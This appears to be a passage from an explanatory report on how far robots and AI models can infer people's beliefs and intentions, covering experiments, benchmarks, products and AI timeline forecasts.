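False beliefs also mattered little for predicting where the pedestrians went. When Doering and colleagues removed the part of the network that inferred beliefs, it predicted their destinations about as accurately as before. A company that trains a robot only to predict people's movements would therefore have little reason to make it good at false beliefs, even though the robot would need that ability to help a guest who is wrong about where her key is.

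A hand-built inverse-planning program that was built with the rules the pedestrians used to choose their routes identified the destination 93.1% of the time after a complete walk, compared with 55.6% for the network. Halfway through, when the route provided less evidence, the two were about equally accurate, at 34.8% and 36.3%. Accurate assumptions about how people act are clearly valuable, but the researchers could supply them only because they had written the simulation.

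Doering and colleagues do not claim that beliefs and desires can be identified from behaviour alone. They used simulated pedestrians because records of real people's movements don't include what those people believed. With such records, nobody could check whether a network had inferred a belief or only learned a pattern that tends to accompany it. People could be asked afterwards, but their memories may be unreliable. For example, a hotel guest who has since found her key may not remember where she first thought it was.

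## What more would a service robot need?

Anyone who reads the Sally-Anne story learns from the text that Sally was out of the room when Anne moved the chocolate. The writer has already decided who matters, what each person could see and which events to mention, which helps a language model answer questions about the story. A hotel robot has to notice such things for itself. It also has to act while the guest is still there, and its mistakes can annoy or harm her. It could therefore lag years behind a chatbot that uses the same language model.

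### A mistake at the bathroom door

Suppose the robot is putting towels on a shelf when a cleaner moves a guest's key from the desk to the bedside drawer. The guest is in the bathroom with the door ajar. A few minutes later she comes out, glances at the bedside table and opens the desk drawer. The robot now has to do five things that a text model is usually spared:

1. Work out what the guest could see. This depends on her line of sight through the gap in the door, which is different from the robot's own.
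2. Follow her gaze and gestures. She may have glanced at the bedside table because she knows the key is there, or because she wanted to see the clock.
3. Keep track of several people over days. If her sister is sharing the room, the robot has to remember whose key it is and what each of them has seen or heard since they arrived.
4. Decide within a second or so, before she gives up and leaves for reception.
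5. Weigh the cost of a wrong guess.

Now suppose the robot wrongly judges that the bathroom door was shut. The door was actually open, so the guest saw the cleaner move the key, and she is now looking for a pen. The robot assumes that she can't know about the move, so it interprets her glance at the bedside table as a look at the clock. It concludes that she is searching for her key and interrupts her to say where it is. It also records that she had lost track of the key, and may repeat this to her sister the next day. These errors all result from the robot's misjudgment about the door, since its reasoning about beliefs was sound.

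The robot can limit the damage by staying unsure. If it gives no chance to her having seen the cleaner, no evidence can raise that probability, because Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Suppose instead that it allows a 10% chance, and that her glance is nine times as likely if she saw the cleaner as if she didn't. The glance then raises the probability to 50%, and the robot has good reason to ask what she is looking for before announcing anything.

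A robot made of good parts can still perform badly, because small error rates add up. If it gets each of the five steps right 95% of the time, it will respond correctly only 77% of the time, assuming that errors are independent and any one of them spoils the response. To succeed in 90 of 100 staged incidents, it would need to get each step right about 98% of the time. This calculation is pessimistic, because real errors are sometimes harmless.

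How sure the robot should be before it speaks depends on the benefit b of a correct guess and the harm c of a wrong one. It should speak when the probability of being right is above c ÷ (b + c). If telling the guest where her key is would save her five minutes, and a needless interruption would waste one, the robot should speak if it is more than 17% sure. But the person at the desk might be a thief. If telling a thief where to find the key does as much harm as 95 lost minutes, the robot should be at least 95% sure that it is talking to the guest.

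### A robot that followed people's attention

Researchers were working on the first two steps two decades before ChatGPT. In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Foundations for a Theory of Mind for a Humanoid Robot*, Scassellati (2001) described a system for Cog, a robot with a humanlike head, arms and torso. Scassellati, whose supervisor was Rodney Brooks, drew on psychologists who think that children learn to understand beliefs through simpler skills, such as noticing what someone is looking at.

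Cog picked out things that were moving, brightly coloured or the colour of skin. It treated an object as animate if it moved in ways that simple physical rules couldn't explain. It found faces and estimated which way each head was pointing. It also interpreted some movements as signs of what a person wanted. For example, Cog classed a hand as approaching a toy if the hand's direction of movement was within 20 degrees of the toy on average and the hand never moved further away.

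In one demonstration, a woman turned to look at a toy block, and Cog turned to look at it too. When she reached for the block, Cog classified the movement as an attempt to get it and reached for it as well. This was a real but modest response to her attention and intentions. However, the experimenter told her what to do at each stage, and there were few other things nearby that she might have wanted.

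Cog did not attribute beliefs to anyone. Scassellati suggested adding this ability with the rule "if he sees what I see, then he knows what I know." He wrote that no computer system could yet pass the Sally-Anne task with real people and objects, although the reasoning was trivial once someone had supplied the facts and rules. The main obstacle for robots in 2001 was therefore perception.

His rule would help in the hotel, but it would make mistakes. A guest can look straight at an open drawer without noticing the key in it, or learn where the key is from a phone call that the robot doesn't hear. Cog also judged where people were looking by the direction of their heads, and people often move only their eyes. It had no memory of past events, so it could not have remembered on Tuesday what a guest saw on Monday.

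### Simulating the next move

A robot can also predict people by simulating them. *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) describes robots that carry a simulator of themselves and their surroundings. Before moving, a robot tries out possible actions in the simulator, predicts how everyone nearby would move, and rejects actions that look unsafe. The idea comes from the simulation account of how people understand each other. In most of the experiments, though, the robot predicted others with a much simpler rule, assuming they would keep going straight unless something was in their way.

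In the corridor experiment, a small wheeled robot had to get past five others that stood in for people. The researchers compared a robot that used the simulator with one that only swerved when it got close to something. Each made 54 runs with real robots.

| Average per run | Swerving only | Using the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time with another robot too close | 25.2% | 2.0% |
| Time to cross | 19.6 seconds | 31.6 seconds |
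| Distance travelled | 1.93 metres | 2.65 metres |

The share of unsafe time was 0.3% in runs done entirely in simulation and 2.0% with real robots, so Winfield's statement that the chance of another robot coming too close "falls to zero" is nearly true only of the simulated runs. The result with real robots is still a large improvement, but the robot's journey was slower and longer.

The setup also made the robot's task much easier. A motion-capture system supplied every robot's exact position, so the robot did not have to find the others with a camera. Its simulator ran the same control program as the robots it was predicting. A hotel guest is much harder to see and to predict, and she may change her mind about where she is going.

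In the experiment, the robot had to decide quickly, updating its choice every half second. In that time the computer could simulate about 300 seconds of movement, enough to look ten seconds ahead for 30 possible actions. The robot therefore ignored other robots that were far away. Looking much further ahead would not have helped, because every route eventually leads to some danger, and the robot would have stopped.

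Frequent decisions can also make a robot dither. In another experiment, a robot had to protect two other robots that were heading for danger at the same time. It reconsidered once a second, and in three of five trials it set off towards one and then switched to the other. A hotel robot with the same fault might start towards a confused guest, notice another, and help neither.

When two robots with simulators met head-on, they passed each other smoothly in four runs out of five. In the fifth, both turned the same way and briefly dodged from side to side, as people do on pavements, because each had predicted that the other would go straight. Winfield argues that this demonstrates false beliefs, and each robot did have one. But neither recognised that the other was mistaken, which is what a false-belief task tests.

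In a third type of experiment, which comes closer to understanding purposes, one robot watched another take a detour and then had to copy what the other was trying to do. The watching robot went straight to the goal if an obstacle had blocked the other's direct route, but if that route had been open, it inferred that the detour was deliberate and copied it too. This method is inverse planning, as in the maze experiments, but with physical robots.

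Winfield says that the model "falls far short of a full artificial theory of mind". His robots do not represent emotions, and he is sure they would fail the tests that Premack and Woodruff gave to Sarah.

He also points out that although a care robot may have some model of the elderly woman it looks after, she has no reliable model of the robot. She could lose trust in it when it does something that makes no sense to her. He proposes that she should be able to ask "What would you do if I fell down?" and that the robot should run the situation through its simulator and describe the result. This was a thought experiment, but a robot that could answer such questions would let people discover some of its mistakes before they matter.

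### False-belief tasks with real robots

A few robots have since passed versions of the Sally-Anne task. *A Review of Theory of Mind and Robotics* (Hellou, Vinanzi and Cangelosi, 2025) describes an experiment by Yi Zeng and colleagues with two small humanoid NAO robots. One robot wore a blindfold while an experimenter moved a toy ladybird from a yellow box to a green one. The other had to say where the blindfolded robot thought the ladybird was. Sometimes the blindfold was transparent, so the robot had to consider whether its partner could see through it. This variation is much like Ullman's see-through bag, but with real objects.

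The reviewers' own experiment moved from answering questions to helping a person. Their program used the food-truck style of inverse planning to work out which toy she wanted and where she believed it was after someone had secretly swapped the toys' locations. They tested the program in simulation and then demonstrated it on Pepper, a child-sized humanoid robot, which helped her find the toy. This is applied theory of mind in a physical robot, and the task has the same structure as the case of the guest and her key.

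However, the researchers chose the toys, the boxes and the type of mistake in advance. Pepper did not have to notice that something was wrong while doing another job, or work out which of the hundred objects in a room mattered. Hellou and colleagues write that researchers have mostly developed theory-of-mind models in narrow settings, such as two-dimensional grids, which makes the models hard to use in the real world.

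Gurney, Hughes and colleagues (2025) give a similar picture of the field at the end of 2025 in *Theory of mind in robots and intelligent systems*, an editorial in *Frontiers in Robotics and AI*. They introduce six papers and describe only one as having people and robots do household tasks together. They see significant progress but write that current systems mostly reason about minds only when instructed to. They think spontaneous theory of mind may require new designs, not just larger versions of current models. Two of the four editors had already argued for the importance of spontaneous theory of mind in 2024, so the editorial is not independent support for that view.

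### Sharing a simulated house

Simulated homes let researchers test many more situations than they could stage with real robots. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks for two or more AI agents in a simulated house. For example, the agents may have to put an object on a particular cabinet, but only one of them knows which cabinet, and that agent can't enter the room where the cabinet is. Each agent can send only a few messages. The agent that knows has to tell the right partner in time.

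Before accepting a task, the researchers ran it with all private information shared and rejected it if the agents still failed. Difficulty with moving around or picking things up should therefore not explain the results. They then tested seven models on a sample of standard tasks and a sample of hard ones, running each task three times. They also asked the agents about what their partners knew.

| Model | Standard tasks completed | Standard questions answered | Hard tasks completed | Hard questions answered |
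|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |

The figures are averages over single runs. Some runs were missing for the last three models, and the researchers counted these as failures. No model completed any hard task in all three runs, but the models correctly answered an average of 45.0% of the questions about those tasks. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can often say what their partners know but can't reliably use it.

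The hard tasks exaggerate this gap. A program generated them from examples, about 90% of which were tasks that current models had failed to complete. This selection partly explains the low completion scores, and there was no similar selection for questions that models got wrong. On the standard tasks, both Gemini models did better at acting than at answering questions.

The evidence that the models are unreliable is stronger. Gemini-Flash completed 42.5% of its runs on the standard tasks, but it succeeded in all three runs on only 22.5% of those tasks. A hotel couldn't use a robot that helps a guest once and later fails in the same situation.

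The researchers read 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor coordination. In eight of them, an agent did its part of the job but didn't make sure that the partner who needed to know had found out. A hotel robot would make this mistake if it moved a guest's suitcase out of the corridor and didn't tell her. In seven of the 37, an agent passed on an important fact only after its partner had acted on a wrong guess. In four, an agent wasted messages on the wrong partner or on something unimportant.

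But some of these failures may not be about understanding other minds. The researchers classify 112 of the 300 tasks as requiring an agent only to obtain or pass on a missing fact, without reasoning about what anyone else knows about it. The partners were also AI agents, not people. A person might notice that the robot was confused and correct it, or might behave much less predictably than another copy of a language model.

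### Robots on sale in 2026

NEO, a humanoid home robot from the Norwegian-American company 1X, can understand its owners quite well because another person operates it. It costs about $20,000. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, wrote in July that NEO was due in American homes at the end of the year and that the use of operators raised privacy concerns. In October, the Russian magazine Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) reported that NEO was already on sale but worked under the control of an operator in a virtual-reality headset.

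1X has released detailed figures for the robot's hands. According to 钟 (2026), in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级*, each hand can move in 25 independent ways, and its fingers can sense that a grape is about to slip and support it from below instead of squeezing harder. But engineers had preprogrammed or remotely controlled some of the actions in the demonstration video. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, also thought the impressive hardware still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores.

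There seem to be no comparable figures for how well NEO understands people. A video of it handing its owner the right thing at the right moment would be very weak evidence, since the operator, rather than the robot, may have understood what she wanted.

The operators could still speed up progress. 钟 describes a plan in which AI handles some tasks, people handle the rest, and the robot gathers data that gradually makes it more capable. Developers who want to train robots to understand people have few examples from real homes, so data from thousands of hours of skilled operators helping residents would be valuable. But like records of people's movements, this data would not include what the residents believed. The robot might therefore learn what an operator would do in familiar situations, but not why, and then fail in unfamiliar ones.

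### Seeming to understand

Customers may care less about this than researchers do. In *Service robots with (perceived) theory of mind*, Söderlund (2022) ran two studies of people's reactions to robots in the home. In both, people rated the service higher when they perceived the robot as having more theory of mind, apparently because the robot seemed more human and more useful. Perceived theory of mind had no effect on how creepy the robot seemed, though Söderlund had considered that a capable mind reader might seem creepy because it could do serious harm.

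People also infer theory of mind from skills that have little to do with it. In *When service robots look at themselves in the mirror* (2022), a household robot that seemed able to recognise itself got higher ratings for its service, partly because people credited it with theory of mind and a capacity to learn. But recognising its reflection doesn't help a robot work out where a guest thinks her key is. Scassellati's Cog took its reflection for something animate and would interact with it indefinitely. An engineer could have fixed this with a rule about mirrors, and the 2022 experiment suggests that people would then have rated Cog's understanding of minds more highly.

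Sometimes a robot uses a model of the user's mind mainly to make a good impression. Hellou and colleagues describe an experiment by Jin Joo Lee and colleagues in which children told stories to a robot. The robot estimated how attentive the storyteller thought it was and adjusted its behaviour accordingly. Parents found it more humanlike than a robot that looked highly attentive all the time. This required some applied theory of mind, but only about one narrow question, and a parent could easily take the robot for a good listener in general.

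This tendency is as old as chatbots. Gurney, Hughes and colleagues recall that people who talked to ELIZA, a simple scripted program from 1966, hinted that it understood their psychological needs. A high rating for understanding is therefore poor evidence that a robot understands. Söderlund's studies examine the effects of seeming to understand, and they don't show whether a robot that seems to understand also guesses right more often.

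### When do people want a robot to read the room?

In *When Should AI Read the Room?*, Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 200 US adults in April 2026. Most (89%) said they had already dealt with an AI that seemed socially intelligent. Nearly all of them meant a chatbot, and 72.5% of the whole sample had never used a physical robot.

The researchers described four services, each provided by a chatbot, an autonomous robot or a robot with a remote operator. People said whether they would seek the service out, whether they would avoid it, and whether they would be glad others could have it, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 1. An agent that alerts you when an elderly parent falls scored highest, at 0.74. One that notices you are overwhelmed with work and suggests a break scored lowest, at 0.58. The type of service affected the scores more than whether a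 chatbot or a robot provided it.

People's support for others having these services was 0.20 higher, on the same scale, than their willingness to seek them out for themselves. A company that asks the public whether such robots are a good idea could therefore overestimate how many it will sell. Mathur and colleagues also told people to assume that the agent would do at least as well as an average human, so the scores might be much lower for a robot that often misreads its owner.

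The survey also shows a conflict between the recording people accept and what a robot needs. Between 42.0% and 76.5% would let a socially intelligent home robot record and store speech or video while they were interacting with it, depending on the type of recording and how the robot worked. Only 4.5% to 23.0% accepted continuous recording. But a robot can't tell that a guest didn't see the cleaner move her key unless it was already watching before she needed help. It might be able to delete the video and keep only brief notes on who saw what, though the survey doesn't show whether people would accept that. With strict limits on recording, even a robot with excellent reasoning would have to ask about much of what it missed.

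### Could the appearance be enough?

A robot that only appears to read minds could probably satisfy many hotel guests well before anyone builds a machine with a general theory of mind. Most guests interact with the robot for only a few minutes. If it says "Can I help you find something?" whenever someone opens three drawers in a row, it will often seem perceptive. A guest who has lost her key will be grateful, and she won't see the robot ask the same question to a man who is just unpacking. Remote operators could handle the unusual cases.

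The appearance of understanding would become less effective with longer contact or higher stakes. Someone who lives with a robot for a year will learn what sets off its questions. A fall alarm, the most popular service in the survey, has to distinguish a woman who has fallen from one who is exercising on the floor, and a pleasant manner doesn't help if it gets this wrong. A care robot that seems to understand could even be more dangerous than one that obviously doesn't, because a patient's family may trust it to notice if he only pretends to take his medicine.

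Satisfied customers might also slow progress by giving companies less reason to pay for a better understanding of people. But a company that relies on operators has to keep paying their wages, which gives it a strong reason to automate their work, including working out what residents want. The wage bill could be a useful sign for forecasters. If a company needs one operator for each robot this year and one for every hundred robots in five years, without an increase in complaints or accidents, the robots are probably doing some of the understanding themselves, or at least following rules that work in most homes.

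Good sales and high ratings might be enough to settle a forecast like Brooks's, about a robot that only has to seem as attentive as a dog. But GESDA's early-2026 forecast was for robots that can actually tell what people intend, so settling it would require staging the incident with the guest who is only looking for a pen.

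## How do these forecasts compare with forecasts of other AI capabilities?

Brooks doesn't expect a robot that seems like a dog before 2048, and in early 2026 GESDA put socially sophisticated robots at about 2051. Many forecasts of general machine intelligence also fall near the middle of the century, though such dates look remote beside the progress of AI since 2023. The theory-of-mind forecasts differ from the general ones more in how hard they are to score than in their dates.

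### What AI researchers expect

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results, from 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues in the previous year. About 15% of those contacted took part.

The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A separate question was about "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. Both were about what would be possible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

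| Round | Respondents | Even odds of high-level machine intelligence | Even odds of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The first date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in the next fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

In the last two columns, researchers expect machines to be able to do every job about 70 years after they can do every task. This is odd, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the gap, but they suggest that some respondents may have read the question about jobs as one about adoption, or that thinking through particular occupations changed their expectations.

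Smaller changes in wording mattered too. Researchers asked for the year by which machine intelligence had a 50% chance of arriving put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities by fixed years put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 is a compromise between the two. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that the date also depends on subjective choices about how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves.

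Other surveys have given similar dates. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median of 2040 to 2050 from an earlier poll of experts. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reported a 2019 survey that gave even odds by 2060. So Brooks and GESDA, with dates around 2050, were not unusually pessimistic compared with AI researchers. But Brooks's dates are the earliest he thinks possible, while a median leaves a 50% chance of an earlier date.

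### No question about other minds

Grace and colleagues also asked when 39 tasks would become feasible, but none of them was about theory of mind. The closest was phone banking, in which a machine has to deal with one-off requests as well as human operators do, "without annoying customers more than humans". Winning the World Series of Poker also came close, because it involves guessing what other players think, though a program can play fairly well by calculating odds. One of the four occupations in the survey, retail salesperson, also depends on reading customers.

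Respondents expected AI to be able to handle phone banking within ten years. They gave 22 years for it to routinely prove theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal, and 27 for it to solve a famous open problem. To the extent that phone banking tests social skill, the AI researchers thought it would be easier than these mathematical tasks.

They also named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated. The most popular category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56. If they had thought understanding people was the hardest thing for a machine, one might expect most of them to have named therapists or care workers. Perhaps they chose computing and mathematics most often because people see the difficulties of their own work most clearly.

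### Mathematics came decades early

The forecasts for mathematics were far too slow. In the 2024 round, the median researcher still didn't expect AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them in September 2026, 28 years ahead of that date (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

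A panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute came closer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported in November 2025 that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, such a problem by 2040. OpenAI published its solution less than a year later. Todd, who writes about AI timelines and sat on the panel, had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

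Todd found that most forecasters had also underestimated progress in programming. They expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person three hours, but AI reached that level in April. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most.

However, the forecasts that Todd scored were mostly about mathematics, programming and company revenue. Forecasters who expected little effect on employment and GDP by now were right. Some people were also too optimistic about AI's abilities. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, described extremely rapid progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, first estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised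 this to about 75%.

Accuracy in short-term AI forecasts may not be a good guide to accuracy in long-term ones. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted 2025 progress about as well as those who expected it later. A forecaster's success in predicting last year's benchmarks is therefore only a little more reason to trust their forecast about hotel robots in 2040.

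Like Brooks's "no earlier than" dates, these forecasts are much harder to refute when a milestone seems late than when it arrives early. The first round, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), gave even odds that 20 of 32 milestones would be feasible within ten years, or by about 2026. But Grace and colleagues count a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could choose to do it and succeed in less than a year. In 2023, researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as fast as a shop assistant by 2033, and GESDA reports that robots still struggle with clothes. If no such robot exists in 2034, someone could still argue that a rich laboratory could have built one.

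### General AI forecasts in 2026

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence range from next year to the middle of the century, partly because forecasters define it differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that forecasts from prediction markets and from models based on trends in computing power centre on the 2030s.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives 2050 as the median forecast for when more than half of the institute's own panelists would agree that AGI exists. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for no more than five times what a person costs.

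The AI Futures Project expects a more specific milestone much sooner. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This means roughly that a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most optimistic member, had previously given even odds of this happening before 2029. The group revised its forecast after the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before.

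Lee criticises another forecast, the *State of AI Report 2026*, whose last prediction is "AGI 2027", without a definition. The report's team grades its predictions each year. Of the ten from 2025, it counted two as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. It also has a sensible rule that a prediction with several conditions must meet all of them, which prevents forecasters from claiming success after meeting only the easiest. But nobody can apply that rule to "AGI 2027", because it has no stated conditions.

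Forecasters could use a panel vote to decide whether machines have theory of mind. This would at least produce an answer, but people would then have to predict the voters' opinions as well as the technology. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticises a related question, in which panelists estimated what share of the panel would describe progress by 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid. The institute then presented the answers as the probability of each outcome, but someone who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would not be giving rapid progress a 23% chance.

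### Would general AI include theory of mind?

A forecast of general AI can imply a forecast of theory of mind without mentioning it. If a hotel receptionist needs theory of mind to help guests who have lost things, then high-level machine intelligence, which can do every task better than human workers, must include enough theory of mind to do this too. Anyone who gives high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 should therefore give that kind of theory of mind at least a 50% chance by then.

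The inference is only as reliable as the survey answers it rests on. Full automation of labour also includes the receptionist's job, and the same reasoning applied to that question gives at least a 50% chance only by 2116. Both results could be true because each is only a minimum probability, but the gap suggests that many respondents had not thought about receptionists at all. Other forecasts support even weaker conclusions.

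| Forecast | Date | Would success require theory of mind? |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, high-level machine intelligence | Even odds by 2047 | Yes, wherever a human worker needs it |
| Grace and colleagues, full automation of labour | Even odds by 2116 | Yes, wherever an occupation needs it |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | Median 2050 | Not necessarily, since social tasks could be among the 10% that AI fails |
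| AI Futures Project, superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Only as much as research requires |
| *State of AI Report*, AGI | 2027 | Unclear without a definition |

The forecasting site Metaculus has a long-running question on general AI with more concrete requirements. The system has to get through a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, and also assemble a complicated model car. To avoid being exposed, it would need some understanding of what the judges suspected, but it could probably pass the test without ever noticing, unprompted, that someone was mistaken.

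### A test with a clear answer

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Each problem has a definite answer that a program can check. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest group, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

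Someone who gave even odds in July 2025 that a model would reach 90% by the end of 2028 would have had an answer in fourteen months, and nobody could have objected that the model only seemed to get the answers right. By contrast, people are still arguing about theory-of-mind results from 2023.

Clear answers make progress easier to measure and probably speed it up too. A developer can let a model attempt a huge number of problems, check the results automatically and train it on the successful attempts. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones.

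Parts of theory of mind are easy to verify. A Sally-Anne question has a right answer that a computer can check. In the game where a model had to give Olivia a false belief about a laptop, the program could work out exactly what Olivia believed because it had tracked everything she had seen. Helping a real guest is more open-ended. There is usually no record of what she believed, and one guest who has lost her key may be grateful for a robot's help while another may want to be left alone.

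Models' results on explicit theory of mind are patchier than their results on Tier 4, which suggests that easily checked answers aren't enough for models to master a skill quickly. Their scores in CogToM were particularly low on questions about what someone else can see. This may be partly because the models had to answer without reasoning first, and companies may have had less reason to train them for such questions than for mathematics.

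Answers to social questions are also less certain than numerical answers, because they can remain open to debate. The graduate students who checked CogToM's draft questions, for example, often disagreed about second-order beliefs. If a tenth of a test's official answers are doubtful, a model that scores 90% may have no real room to improve.

Success on tests has also carried over better in mathematics than in theory of mind. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and having new insights, but AI was soon solving open problems too. In the Olivia study, by contrast, the large models that gave the best answers to theory-of-mind questions did worst when they had to act.

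Developers could make applied theory of mind easier to verify by staging incidents with actors. If the experimenters control what an actor sees, they know what she should believe, and a hidden camera can record whether the robot helped. But staging incidents is expensive, and a hotel might manage only a hundred in a day, while a computer can check millions of answers to mathematics problems. Simulations are far cheaper, but their designers have to decide how the simulated people behave, and a robot may learn to predict that behavior rather than the behavior of real people.

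### The OECD's ratings

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises governments, has rated AI against human abilities in nine areas. On its scales, level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 means matching every aspect of the human ability. To earn a level, a system must show most of the abilities it describes consistently and reliably. OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* gives the ratings for November 2024, including these:

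| Area | Rating | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Language models had broad knowledge in many languages, but reasoned poorly and made things up |
| Social interaction | 2 | Chatbots had good social memory but no body or sense of identity, and limited social perception |
| Problem solving | 2 | Specialised programs were superhuman in narrow areas, but language models were too unreliable |
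| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Robots did set tasks in orderly places, but couldn't reliably do tasks with several steps or work with people |

Sony's robot dog Aibo also got a 2 for social interaction, for nearly opposite reasons. It had a body, an identity and basic social perception, but was much worse than a chatbot at solving social problems. A robot running a good language model might combine the strengths of both, although this seems difficult, judging by the robots in the previous section.

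Brian Scassellati, who gave the robot Cog its simple social skills in 2001, co-wrote the OECD's social scale. In the full version, a level 3 system can read body language and infer what people intend, for example to take turns with drivers at a junction. A level 4 system understands motives and can decide when to interrupt a group or how to attract a waiter's attention. A level 5 system fits into any social setting, learns new norms and can describe a scene from someone else's point of view. A hotel robot that noticed a guest searching the wrong drawer and judged whether to interrupt her would be working at about level 4.

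The OECD's statement that AI "lacks theory of mind" and therefore can't infer social intentions is too sweeping even for late 2024, when GPT-4 had already matched adults on several tests. Level 3 of the OECD's own problem-solving scale includes theory-of-mind reasoning for problems described in words, and the OECD credits some systems with part of that level. The two statements are easier to reconcile if the first is about noticing intentions in a live situation and the second is about answering questions.

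The social rating also measures things other than theory of mind. Level 5, the top rating, requires a body, a lasting identity and memory of past encounters, so a chatbot could not reach it even if it understood people perfectly. A forecaster therefore can't tell from the rating of 2 how much of the shortfall is due to a lack of understanding.

The ratings describe how good AI was and don't predict when it will improve. They also predate GPT-5 and the other models behind most of the recent results on theory of mind. The OECD plans to review agents released in 2025 in its next edition. A low rating doesn't necessarily mean progress will be slow. AI was rated 2 for problem solving, the same as for social interaction, and less than two years later OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem. Few people who saw that rating would have predicted this result, although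 mathematics is only part of the problem-solving scale, whose upper levels also cover everyday and social problems.

### A small part of a larger test

A test of general AI can include theory of mind but give it little weight. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, divides human intelligence into ten equally weighted areas and scores AI systems out of 100%. Theory of mind is one component of one area, on-the-spot reasoning, so a system could fail it completely and still score more than 90%. The scheme is explicit, but its total is a very poor measure of whether a machine understands people.

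A bet between the AI critic Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, has a similar problem. Brundage wins if a panel of judges decides that AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, about a year from now. One task is to watch a new film and explain the characters' conflicts and motives, and another is to do much the same for a new novel. Brundage could win even if AI failed both, so the outcome of the bet may not show whether AI can do either.

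The two tasks would still be a better target than those in most theory-of-mind forecasts. They involve new material, many characters and changing motives, and judges can compare the system's explanation with what ordinary viewers understood. But they test explicit theory of mind, and much of the noticing has already been done for the system. For example, a hotel robot would have to decide for itself to look at a woman's face as she opens the wrong drawer, while a director would have already chosen the close-up for a film's viewers.

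### Forecasts of conscious AI

Forecasters have also given dates for "digital minds", meaning computer systems with subjective experience. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed experts, whose median estimate was a 20% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050. The 50% date is again the middle of the century, and people could also disagree about whether this forecast had come true.

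The problem is much worse for consciousness. If a machine said it was in pain and behaved accordingly, people who disagreed about whether it felt anything might have no experiment to settle the question, and might also disagree about whether to switch it off.

In a test of theory of mind, the experimenter can check whether the machine is right. For example, she knows that a guest thinks her key is in the desk because she made sure the guest didn't see it being moved. Philosophers can still argue about whether a machine that responds correctly in thousands of unfamiliar cases really has a theory of mind, but a forecaster can define success by the responses. Today's forecasts lack a clear criterion mostly because the people who made them chose not to set one, and they could still do so.

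### Harder, or harder to score?

Machines may really find social ability harder than mathematics. Or theory-of-mind forecasts may look slow because no result could count as success.

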